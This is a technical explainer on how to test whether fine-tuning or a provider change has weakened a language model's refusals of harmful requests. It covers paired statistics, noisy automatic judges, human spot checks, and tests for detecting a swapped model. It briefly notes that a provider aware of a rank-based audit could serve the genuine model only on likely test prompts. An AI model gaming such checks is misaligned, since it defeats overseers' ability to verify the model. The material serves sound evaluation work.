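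The reference model hardly refused the fair-lending prompts, and the fine-tuned model probably refused only two fewer, a fall that Seth and colleagues call a collapse. All the fair-lending percentages are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the set held just 24 prompts. The increase in biased justifications, from about 16 replies to 23, is better evidence of harm, and a tester who counted only refusals would have missed that increase.

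### SafeTune's average over seven benchmarks

The credit-risk case comes from a demonstration of SafeTune, Seth and colleagues' software library for measuring and repairing safety drift. SafeTune summarises a model's refusals of harmful requests as the plain average of its refusal rates on seven benchmarks:

$$\overline{RR} = \frac{1}{7} \sum_{b=1}^{7} RR_b$$

It reports over-refusal separately, using 1,320 harmless prompts that sound alarming. If those counted towards the average, a model could raise its safety score by refusing harmless questions.

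Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on up to five kinds of harmless data, using the same training recipe each time. This table gives each reference model's average refusal rate and the change after fine-tuning, in percentage points:

| Model | Reference | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
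| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models scored below their references. Most of the drops are too large to be due to chance. But each figure comes from one training run and one set of replies, so Qwen's 0.3-point drop after code training is not evidence of drift.

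An average also hides disagreement between benchmarks. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, although both consist of plainly harmful requests. The scoring may account for part of the gap. SafeTune uses a trained judge for HarmBench, but for AdvBench it checks for standard refusal phrases at the start of the reply, and a fine-tuned model may have learned to refuse in other words. The average also weights every benchmark equally, so one request in the smallest (200 requests) counts more than six times as much as one in the largest (1,290). The average is a useful summary, but a tester should publish the seven separate rates alongside it.

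### A worked example

Suppose a tester sends 400 harmful prompts to both models and gets the following counts. The numbers are invented.

| | Tested model refuses | Tested model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference model refuses** | 280 | 40 |
| **Reference model answers** | 12 | 68 |

The reference model refused 320 prompts (80%) and the tested model refused 292 (73%), a net fall of 7 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 52 prompts on which the models differed, because the 348 on which they agreed don't show whether refusals became more or less common.

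If the two models really had the same tendency to refuse each prompt, every disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Let b be the number of prompts that only the reference model refused and c the number that only the tested model refused. Under the coin-toss assumption, b has mean (b + c)/2 and variance (b + c)/4. The squared distance of b from its mean, divided by the variance, simplifies to

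$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-12)^2}{52} = \frac{28^2}{52} \approx 15.1$$

A value this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tests (p ≈ 0.0001), so the tester can be confident that refusals have fallen. Treating the 80% and 73% as results from two separate sets of 400 prompts would have given much weaker evidence (p ≈ 0.02), because it ignores the pairing.

The formula is a poor approximation when there are few disagreements, but the tester can then calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. Five disagreements in the same direction give p = 0.06, and six give p = 0.03, so a handful of changed answers is weak evidence even when they all change the same way.

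The same test can compare two versions of a prompt on one model. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) applies it to 300 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the victim is described as an intimate partner.

Weidener and colleagues applied McNemar's test to successive versions of Claude Opus. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, three of 703 matched pairs changed from answer to refusal and three changed from refusal to answer. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 112 changed to refusal and one changed to an answer.

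Each prompt was sent five times, so those 112 changes are not independent, and it is safer to count prompts. Nearly all the changes come from 23 prompts on which the majority of replies switched to refusal, and no prompt switched the other way. This still strongly supports the conclusion, because if each switch were equally likely to go in either direction, all 23 would go the same way only about once in four million attempts.

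The tester can also report what share of the original refusals disappeared. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), a study of models that store their working memory in compressed form, uses this as its main safety measure because prompts that the model never refused can't lower it. In the invented example, it is 40 out of 320, or 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 17%. But the reference model refuses some of the 320 prompts only most of the time, so a few refusals would have disappeared even if the tester had sent the prompts to the reference model again.

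Testing many groups of prompts separately also raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent groups and a threshold of p < 0.05, there is a 40% chance of at least one when nothing has changed. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, as Weidener and colleagues did for their three comparisons of Opus versions.

### When the changes cancel out

Now suppose the 52 disagreements split evenly, so that the reference model and the tested model each refuse 26 prompts that the other does not. The refusal rates are identical and McNemar's statistic is zero, even though the models disagree on 13% of the prompts. Fine-tuning may have removed refusals on one subject and added them on another.

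*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found changes of this kind in ordinary question answering when it compared models with compressed versions of themselves, whose weights were stored less precisely. Accuracy usually stayed within 1%, but many individual answers changed. With one 4-bit method, 8–16% of answers flipped on a hard general-knowledge test and 3–6% on an easier one.

However, randomness alone might explain the 52 disagreements. To find out, the tester has to run the reference model twice on the 400 prompts and count how many times the two runs differ. If they differ on about 50 prompts, the comparison gives no sign of a change, but if they differ on 20, the tested model probably behaves differently.

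It is better still to run both models twice, because the tested model may be more or less erratic than the reference. For a given prompt i, let rᵢ be the probability that the reference model refuses and tᵢ the probability that the tested model refuses. The models disagree with probability rᵢ(1 − tᵢ) + tᵢ(1 − rᵢ). Two runs of the reference model disagree with probability 2rᵢ(1 − rᵢ), and two runs of the tested model with probability 2tᵢ(1 − tᵢ). Subtracting the average of the two self-disagreements from the disagreement between the models leaves

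$$r_i(1-t_i) + t_i(1-r_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[2r_i(1-r_i) + 2t_i(1-t_i)\right] = (r_i - t_i)^2$$

A tester can compare how often the two models disagree about refusing a prompt with how often each model disagrees with itself when given the same prompt again. If the reference model disagrees with itself on 20 prompts and the tested model on 24, the average is 22, so 52 disagreements between the models is an excess of 30. The expected excess is zero only if the two models are equally likely to refuse each prompt. To check whether chance could produce an excess this large, the tester can repeatedly shuffle which replies to each prompt belong to which model and recalculate. Tests that compare whole distributions of output extend the same idea beyond refusals.

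### How far safety scores move by themselves

A model's replies to the same harmful prompt quite often vary in how much they help. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each across four temperatures. Depending on the model, the replies to 18–28% of the prompts received more than one label (refusal, partial help or full help). Even at temperature 0, labels differed among the five replies for 5–12% of the prompts, compared with roughly 13–24% at temperature 1. These figures overstate how often two runs would differ, because five or 20 replies are more likely than two to include a change.

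Temperature zero should give the same reply every time, but small rounding differences in the hardware can change a token. One Qwen model gave identical text in all five runs for only 17.6% of prompts. Some of the mixed labels came from the judge, which occasionally labelled the same text differently.

The instability depends heavily on the subject. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the requests about self-harm. A tester whose prompt set includes many copyright requests should expect a lot of random disagreement. For that model, a single reply at temperature zero matched the majority of five replies 98.7% of the time, so repeats added little. The match rate was 90.3% at temperature 1, and Larsen recommends more than three replies per prompt.

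Fraser and colleagues measured the effect of this randomness on overall benchmark scores. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on two sets of general instructions, training each combination five times with different random seeds. When they put the same 440 harmful requests to a model five times, the scores varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. A tester who measures only the reference model's randomness may therefore underestimate the noise in the comparison.

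The seed used in training had a larger effect. After four passes through one dataset, the Llama model might answer 73% or 82% of the harmful requests depending on the seed, a wider gap than the 7 points in the worked example. This doesn't undermine a test of one finished model, whose seed is fixed, but a vendor who repeats the training may produce a model with noticeably different safety behaviour, which the old test result won't cover.

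On average, the fine-tuned Llama models answered more harmful requests at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models. If a tester runs the reference model at zero and the service uses a higher default temperature, the comparison could show drift where there is none.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which on average became less willing to answer harmful requests. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures during or after fine-tuning. Partway through, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the benchmark's ten questions about promoting political beliefs, so they had to leave those questions out. Testers of commercial services may run into the same problem. If they drop a prompt for one model, they have to drop it for the other too.

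Vishnubhotla and colleagues, from the same research group, later found that the choice of benchmark and judge could change whether fine-tuning appeared to have made a model less safe. In their experiments, most of which used training tasks with checkable answers, harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they had started. Fraser and colleagues saw no such recovery in their open models, so the length of training can also reverse a result.

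### Refusals that change with the wording

Rewording a request can change the refusal rate far more than repeating it does. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that eight models tended to refuse and replaced one alarming word in each with a milder synonym. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a neutral word changed them by at most 2 points. The refusal rate on a test set therefore depends partly on the words in its prompts.

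The form of a question can matter even more. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) tested several ways of asking a model to suggest local businesses and professionals. The model never refused when asked for a list, but when the question was about advice or trust, it refused 64–84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes.

Even paraphrasing the context around a request can change how often a model refuses it. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models refused more when told that a request came from a lawyer or a supreme court. Rewording the lawyer's introduction barely changed the number of refusals from Llama (11 and 12 out of 200) but changed it considerably for Apertus (34 and 57).

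Meguimtsop and Acuna found that turning an instruction into a question about whether the action was acceptable had the largest effect, raising refusals from 52% to 88%. This rephrasing also changes the task, because a model can easily answer that something is unacceptable without declining to produce anything the user has asked for.

A model with a high overall refusal rate can still refuse many requests unreliably. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) tested 25 rewordings each of requests that two GPT-4-series models had refused. The models refused about 95% of the rewordings, but for 28–32% of the original requests they failed to refuse at least one version. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen and Qian, 2026), which measured AI agents' task scores rather than refusals, found that harmless rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as repeating the same test.

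The paired comparison deals with part of this problem, because both models receive the same words, but it can't show that the result would hold for other wordings. Fine-tuning might make a model answer blunt instructions without changing how it responds to polite questions, and a test set with only one style would exaggerate or miss the drift. Writing several versions of each request addresses this.

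When a test uses four versions of each of 100 requests, the sample size is 100 rather than 400, because versions of the same request tend to be refused or answered together. The tester can calculate the change in refusal rate for each request, average these changes, and estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the requests, keeping all four versions of each together.

### When no reference model is available

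Many testers can't query the model the vendor started from. The vendor may not name it, or its developer may have withdrawn it. There are three common substitutes, and each weakens the conclusion.

An earlier snapshot of the same service is usually the closest match. Weidener and colleagues used older versions of Claude Opus, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou did the same with GPT-4. The comparison shows only what has changed since the snapshot, so it misses any drift from fine-tuning the vendor did before then. The filters may also have changed between versions. Almost all Anthropic refusals in *RefusalBench* cited safety policy in a similar way, which Weidener and colleagues think points to a filter with a few standard responses. They therefore treat their results as describing Anthropic's whole service and not just the model's weights.

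Providers often retire old versions, so a customer who expects to need a baseline should record one early. The record should include the full replies and settings, because refusal rates alone can't be rescored when a better judge becomes available.

Public weights are the best substitute if the vendor built on an open model and says which one. The tester can download the original and run it as often as necessary, but needs suitable hardware and has to guess some of the vendor's settings, such as the system prompt, temperature and numerical precision. As the research on compressed models showed, a difference in precision alone can change individual answers. The downloaded model also lacks any filters that the vendor has added, so extra refusals by the service may come from those filters rather than from training. The tester also has to trust the vendor's account of where the model came from.

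Sibling models, meaning others from the same developer or family, are the weakest substitute. In May 2026, overall refusal rates in *RefusalBench* ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models given identical prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had similar rates, at 75.0% and 74.6%, but GPT-5.5 refused 65.8% and GPT-5.4 Mini only 20.7%. A tester who used GPT-5.4 Mini as a stand-in for GPT-5.5 would find a 45-point "change" that had nothing to do with fine-tuning. Using several siblings helps because it shows how much they normally differ. A result well outside their range is a reason to investigate further, but it does not measure drift.

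A tester who has no substitute for the original model can still compare the service's refusals with a fixed standard, such as the 15 requests that any well-trained model should decline. A service that answers most of them has a safety problem, whether or not the original model refused them.

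## Errors in the automatic scoring of replies

Comparing two models prompt by prompt works only if their replies are labelled correctly. A tester with hundreds of replies usually leaves the labelling to an automatic judge, which makes mistakes. Mistakes that affect both models equally only make differences between them harder to see. Mistakes are more dangerous when fine-tuning changes a model's writing style and the judge responds to the style, because the safety score then changes even though the replies are no more or less harmful than before.

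### Four ways to label a reply

The simplest method is phrase matching. A program searches each reply for standard refusal wording such as "Sorry, I can't" and counts replies without it as answers. This works acceptably when refusals are short and formulaic. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of replies to XSTest's questions.

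Matching replies against a list of refusal phrases can fail badly on more varied text. *CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) tested a widely used list of thirteen phrases on 4.2 million training examples. Of the replies that matched the list, 81% had done what the user asked, because ordinary answers also contain phrases like "I cannot". The list missed 94% of the replies that withheld what the user wanted. Many of those were not safety refusals (a passage might not contain the answer to a question, for example), so this was a harsher test than a safety benchmark. But a fine-tuned model that refuses in its own words, or replies to everything with a single letter, can cause similar errors.

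Trained classifiers learn from replies that people have labelled. One such classifier, WildGuard, matched the human consensus on 96.3% of the XSTest replies. How well a classifier performs depends heavily on what it was trained to detect. In Glass and Miron's data, three classifiers trained to recognise refusals found between 0.4% and 17.0% of the replies that people had labelled as non-compliant. WildGuard, which assesses whether the reply answered the request, found 94.1%.

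A general-purpose language model can also judge replies by following a written policy. The policy is easy to inspect and change, but the choice of model matters just as much. When Glass and Miron gave two models the same instructions, one agreed with human judgements on 83.3% of 450 replies and the other on 50.7%. Even the better model was inconsistent: over five passes through the data, more than half of the replies it flagged in any one pass went unflagged in at least one other.

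Judges seem least reliable on subjects for which vendors often fine-tune. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models label the same replies. The judges were fairly consistent about violence and crime, and much less consistent about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by labelling most of that advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it. A tester who used Haiku to score a financial chatbot might therefore measure how often it gave financial advice rather than how often the advice was dangerous.

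Automatic scoring is usually checked against human readers, but they also disagree, mostly over replies that only partly help. On the XSTest replies, pairs of human annotators agreed 89.7–95.3% of the time, so WildGuard agreed with the consensus about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

Judges do not always err in the same direction, so no standard correction could suit them all. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that people found a real answer in 27.2% of 500 replies that a judge had labelled as refusals. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a different judge disagreed with people on 14 of 200 replies, and in 13 of those it had called a harmful reply safe.

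### How a score can change when the harm does not

Let θ be the share of a model's replies that are really harmful, s the probability that the judge flags a harmful reply, and f the probability that it flags a harmless one. The expected share of flagged replies is

$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

If s and f are the same for the reference model (R) and the tested model (T), subtracting one equation from the other gives

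$$p_T - p_R = (s-f)(\theta_T - \theta_R)$$

Since s − f is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, a judge with the same error rates on both models makes a real change look smaller. A judge can exaggerate a change on average only if its error rates differ between the two models.

Suppose that 10% of replies from both the reference model and the tested model are harmful, and that the judge flags 90% of these replies. The judge also wrongly flags 1% of the reference model's harmless replies but 11% of the tested model's, perhaps because fine-tuning has made them blunter. It then flags 9.9% of the reference model's replies and 18.9% of the tested model's, although both models produce harmful replies at the same rate. With a few hundred prompts, the paired test would easily find this difference statistically significant.

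A tester who knows the error rates can work backwards:

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, this gives 10% for both models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and estimate s and f from a sample that people have labelled. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled replies are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. They show that the correction still works when the proportion of bad replies changes, provided s and f stay the same.

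That condition often fails between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges grade answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened the false gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points. This was an extreme case, because the judges were little better than chance on Gemma's answers. But the same problem arises whenever two models write differently, so a tester who uses the correction needs human labels for replies from both the reference model and the tested model.

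### Korean replies and their human readers

In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham measured how much of an apparent safety drift people could confirm. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless everyday instructions in each of English, Korean and Chinese, and ran the training with three random seeds. Each model then replied to 291 harmful requests in each language, and Qwen3Guard, an open guard model, labelled the replies.

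The judge flagged 5.2% of Korean replies before fine-tuning and 17.9% after, averaged over the seeds, and every seed showed a clear increase. In English the share rose by only 0.9 points, well within chance. Some of the Korean training text was poor, so the team also trained models with no Korean. The share of these models' Korean replies that the judge flagged still rose to about 18%.

Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read Korean replies from the original model and one of the fine-tuned models, without being told which was which. They found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points for the fine-tuned model, about 40% to 75% of the 14.1 points the judge had measured. So the drift was real, but the judge had overstated it.

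One of the paper's authors had read two earlier sets of replies and detected no rise in unsafe replies in either, but the sets were small. Across both sets, the author marked 6 replies from the original model and 16 from the fine-tuned one as unsafe. The judge flagged 8 and 29 on the same prompts, so the author's increase was about half the judge's, similar to what the later readers found.

Among replies that the author marked safe, the judge flagged 4 of 245 from the original model and 15 of 224 from the fine-tuned one. Among those marked unsafe, it flagged 5 of 11 from the original model and 17 of 20 from the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning seems to have increased both the judge's false alarm rate and the share of unsafe replies it caught, and both changes exaggerate the measured rise. This evidence is weak because only one person marked the replies and only 31 were unsafe, but it fits the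 pattern in the equations above.

Although the model's name was hidden, readers could often guess which model had written a Korean reply. The original model's replies were longer, and 34% of them hit the length limit, compared with 8% of the fine-tuned model's. Two of the outside readers also marked replies to 40 English prompts, and both marked slightly fewer replies unsafe for the fine-tuned model than for the original. This suggests that they did not generally mark the fine-tuned model more harshly.

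The results were less clear for a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B. The share of Korean replies that the judge flagged rose from 19.2% to 40.3%, but only two of the four readers detected an increase. On the same 100 replies, the author marked 57 unsafe and the other three readers marked between 20 and 29, so their standards clearly differed. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham call the Granite rise likely but not established, which seems right.

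### Subtracting the flags on harmless prompts

A cheaper check is to score replies to harmless prompts with the same judge. Few of these replies should be harmful, so if fine-tuning makes the judge flag many more of them, it is probably reacting to something other than harm. On 250 harmless XSTest questions in Korean, the flagged share rose from 5.6% to 11.1%, an increase of 5.5 points after rounding. Subtracting this from the rise on harmful prompts gives

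$$12.7 - 5.5 = 7.2 \text{ points}$$

with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 12.4. That is 57% of the original rise, in the middle of the range that the three outside readers found.

The subtraction assumes that all the extra flags on harmless prompts were false alarms, and that false alarms increased by the same amount on harmful prompts. Either assumption could be wrong. A model that refuses less will answer more of XSTest's alarming-sounding questions, so some of the extra flags may have correctly marked unsuitable replies, but nobody read those replies to check. If some flags were correct, the subtraction removes too much.

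The base rates are another reason not to take the method literally. The judge flagged 5.6% of the original model's replies to harmless Korean prompts and 5.2% of its replies to harmful ones. If the false alarm rate had been the same for both, every flag on the harmful prompts would have been a false alarm, but the readers agreed with several of them. The correction therefore works only if the *increase* in false alarms is the same for both sets, even though the rates themselves differ.

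The same subtraction gives negative results in the other languages. In Chinese, flags rose by 4.4 points on harmful prompts and by 7.5 on harmless ones, a difference of −3.1. In English, the difference is −2.8. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have made the model safer in both languages, since it refused fewer harmful requests in both. The Chinese increase may instead be entirely due to the judge. The harmless-prompt check is a good way to tell that a rise is suspect, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much of the rise is real.

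Subtracting the increase in flags on harmless prompts is also relevant to two results from the same paper on why harmless training weakens refusals. The Korean rate rose by 4.5 points in the model trained to summarise news, and this result stands because the model's flags on harmless Korean prompts did not increase. Applying a quarter of the fine-tuning change raised the Korean rate by 4.0 points, but the subtraction reduces this to 3.2, with an interval that just includes zero. The evidence that such a small change does harm is therefore weaker than it first appeared.

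### When the replies make no sense

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on several tasks, including multiple-choice science questions and reading questions that call for "True" or "False". They then sent the models 1,840 harmful prompts and scored the replies with Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. Some of the fine-tuned models gave single-letter replies, which are meaningless but which a judge still has to label.

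Llama Guard labelled many single-letter replies unsafe after models were trained on the one-letter questions. The flagged share rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3-8B. If taken at face value, these increases would be among the worst effects of harmless fine-tuning in the literature. In another case, a model trained on true-or-false questions replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and the judge labelled that reply unsafe too.

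The error doesn't always make a model look worse. Llama-3.1-8B's share of flagged replies barely changed after the one-letter training (5.1% to 6.5%), and Qwen3-4B's fell to 5.2% after the true-or-false training. If the replies behind that fall were equally meaningless, the fall is weak evidence of safety, just as the rises are weak evidence of harm.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how surprising a separate language model finds a piece of text. For a reply of N tokens, it is

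$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the separate model gives to each token w. Garbled text has high perplexity. The calculation needs only the text of the reply, so a black-box tester can do it with any small open model that handles the language well. In the Qwen3-4B experiments, the flagged share rose along with perplexity.

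Perplexity won't catch a fluent reply that is off topic, such as a hotel booking in answer to a question about explosives. The judge needs a separate label for such replies, like the label for incoherent replies in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), which also covers off-topic nonsense. A tester should report the share of incoherent replies separately. If it is large, the tester may need to prompt the model in the format it was trained on, for instance with multiple-choice questions about harmful tasks, to tell whether it is safe.

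### Refusal and harm are different measurements

Even on coherent replies, two accurate judges can disagree because they measure different things. A model asked how to hurt someone might discuss why people become violent and where to get help. This reply is neither a refusal nor harmful, so a judge that checks for refusal can mark it as a failure while a judge that checks for harm passes it.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on the everyday Alpaca instructions, using Llama Guard to label harmful replies and SORRY-Bench's own judge to label replies that complied with the request. Compliance was generally more common than harm. For the smallest Llama model, harm fell and compliance rose as training continued. Someone could therefore honestly report that training made this model safer or less safe, depending on which measure they used.

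The clearest reversal between benchmarks came after Llama-3.1-8B was trained on school maths problems. It then produced fewer harmful replies than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on a set of 500 requests with plainly harmful intent, even though the same judge scored both sets. The tester should therefore choose the prompts and the measure that suit the question before looking at the results. Harmful advice probably matters more than lost refusals for a patient chatbot, but the refusal rate may be more useful for detecting whether someone has changed the model.

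### Using a second judge and a human sample

Using a second judge from a different developer is an easy way to find doubtful labels. The tester can repeat the whole comparison with the second judge to see whether the conclusion holds. The rate at which the judges agree is also informative, especially if it is lower for the tested model. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, two judges agreed on 98.7% of replies from the original models and those fine-tuned with small adapters, but on only 93.3% of replies from models fine-tuned with all weights trainable, which wrote less fluently.

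Raw agreement can flatter the judges when one label dominates. Two judges that each label a random 99% of replies safe will agree about 98% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_{\text{observed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two judges above, kappa was 0.96 and 0.86.

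Two judges can also make the same mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with people on replies to jailbreak attempts and found that for some kinds of request the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. The people in that study read only replies that another judge had already flagged, so its findings apply mainly to difficult cases. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a human reader disagreed with 8 of the 89 labels that two judges had agreed on. In seven of these, both judges had marked the reply as declining when the reader thought it complied.

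People therefore have to read some of the replies. They can learn more from a given number if the sample favours prompts on which the judge's labels for the two models differ, because these prompts produce the measured change. In the Korean test, the labels differed on 53 of the 291 prompts. The first outside reader marked both models' replies to all 53 and to 172 of the other 238. This reader found 16 more unsafe replies from the fine-tuned model than from the original on the 53 prompts, and one more on the 172.

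The tester then has to undo the uneven sampling. Each of the 172 prompts stands for 238/172 ≈ 1.38 prompts in the full set, so the estimated rise is

$$\frac{16 + 1 \times \frac{238}{172}}{291} \approx 6.0\%$$

which is the 6.0-point figure given earlier. Leaving out the weights would have given 17 out of 225, or 7.6%. Reading only the 53 prompts would be quicker still, but it would miss any harm that the judge had overlooked in one model's reply, or flagged wrongly in the other's, where its two labels happened to match.

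The sheet should list each prompt with its reply, in random order, without the model's name or the judge's label. Readers need to know the language well and should not know which result the tester expects. At least two readers should mark the same replies, because a single reader with unusual standards, like the author on Granite, can change the conclusion.

Reading replies also exposes software faults. While running their tests, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham reported 26 bugs and gaps in the tools they used. One caused SafeTune to count a reply as a successful attack if the model ran out of space while reasoning, before it began to answer. A tester would probably notice this within a few minutes of reading. Even reading 640 replies took the first outside reader less than two hours.

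## Statistical tests for whether the served model has changed

A comparison of refusals takes hundreds of prompts, a judge and some human reading. If a tester only wants to know whether the model behind a service has changed, it takes less work to compare the replies statistically, ignoring what they mean. The tester can use a two-sample test, which checks whether a set of outputs collected today could have come from the same source as a set collected from the service last month, or from the reference model.

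Let P(y | x) be the probability that the first source gives reply y to prompt x, and let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the second source. The test starts from the assumption that nothing has changed, known as the null hypothesis:

$$H_0:\quad P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every test prompt } x \text{ and reply } y$$

The tester then computes a single number from the two sets of outputs, called the statistic, which tends to grow as the sources diverge. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. A tester who reports a change whenever p < 0.05 accepts a false positive rate of 5%. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change.

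Detecting a change by comparing samples of replies is difficult because language models can give so many different replies. Each token in a Llama 3 reply can be any of 128,256, so two samples of 50-token replies may have no reply in common even if they come from the same model. A practical test has to simplify the replies or use very short ones.

As with refusals, comparing the model's replies with last month's doesn't detect fine-tuning done before then. Comparing them with the reference model's replies can, but it also picks up the effects of the vendor's system prompt and hardware.

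### Comparing whole replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole replies to a small set of prompts. In their main experiments, the prompts were 25 random 100-character extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, and the model had to continue each one for up to 50 tokens. They sampled about ten replies per prompt from each source at a temperature of 1. The similarity of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token:

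$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here L is the maximum length, and the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares similarity within each source with similarity between them:

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

If P and Q are the same, two replies from different sources are on average as alike as two from the same source, so the terms cancel. The comparison of refusals likewise subtracts each model's disagreement with itself from the disagreement between the models.

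The tester can get a p-value from a permutation test. For each prompt, the tester pools the replies from both sources, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD. If 8 of 1,000 random splits give a value at least as large as the real one, p is 0.008. A tester with the reference model can instead draw fresh pairs of samples from it to see how large the MMD gets by chance, which may give the test more power.

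With ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarked models and models with compressed weights. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or code. After one pass through the data, the test detected both kinds of fine-tuning more than half the time, even though all its prompts came from Wikipedia. A tester therefore doesn't have to guess which domain the vendor fine-tuned on to notice a change.

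The main weakness is that the similarity measure compares each position separately. Suppose one model replies "Yes, safe" or "No, unsafe" with equal probability, and another replies "Yes, unsafe" or "No, safe". Each word is equally common in each position, so the MMD is zero even though the two models never give the same reply. Real models are unlikely to match so exactly at every position, but the test can miss subtler differences for the same reason. For example, it had much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights, though many testers would not mind missing that difference.

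Replies are much easier to compare when the model must choose from a fixed set of options. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask models to pick from a small set, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they favour. The paper uses this to audit relays, companies that resell access to other developers' models and could secretly substitute cheaper ones.

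An audit uses five such prompts, 50 times each, and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted source. A chi-squared test for each prompt checks whether the proportions of each option differ between the two sets of answers. Miao and colleagues then combine the five p-values with a formula that lets one very small value dominate, because some prompts may not distinguish a particular pair of models. Across 240 pairings of 16 models, the test clearly distinguished substitutes from the original, at a cost of $0.003 to $0.048 per audit for the four models they priced. But all the substitutes were entirely different models. A fine-tuned version may still favour mostly the same options as the original, so these results are weak evidence of how well the test would detect fine-tuning.

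### Checking replies against a local copy

If the reference model is open, the tester can run it locally and use its token probabilities, even when the service returns only text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) introduced a test based on this approach.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that takes one reply per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the local model. The test scores each reply using the local model's ranking of possible tokens from most to least probable, so a reply made of unusual tokens scores higher than a predictable one. If the service runs the same model, its reply's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local scores. Over many prompts, these positions should therefore be spread evenly, and the tester reports a change if they bunch together more than chance would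 plausibly explain.

The rank-based test needs only one request to the service per prompt, so it is cheap and hard for a provider to notice. However, the tester needs the reference model's weights and hardware that can run it, which rules out closed models. Zhu and colleagues did not try the test against a provider who knew how it worked. Such a provider could use the genuine model to answer the prompts most likely to produce unusual ranks.

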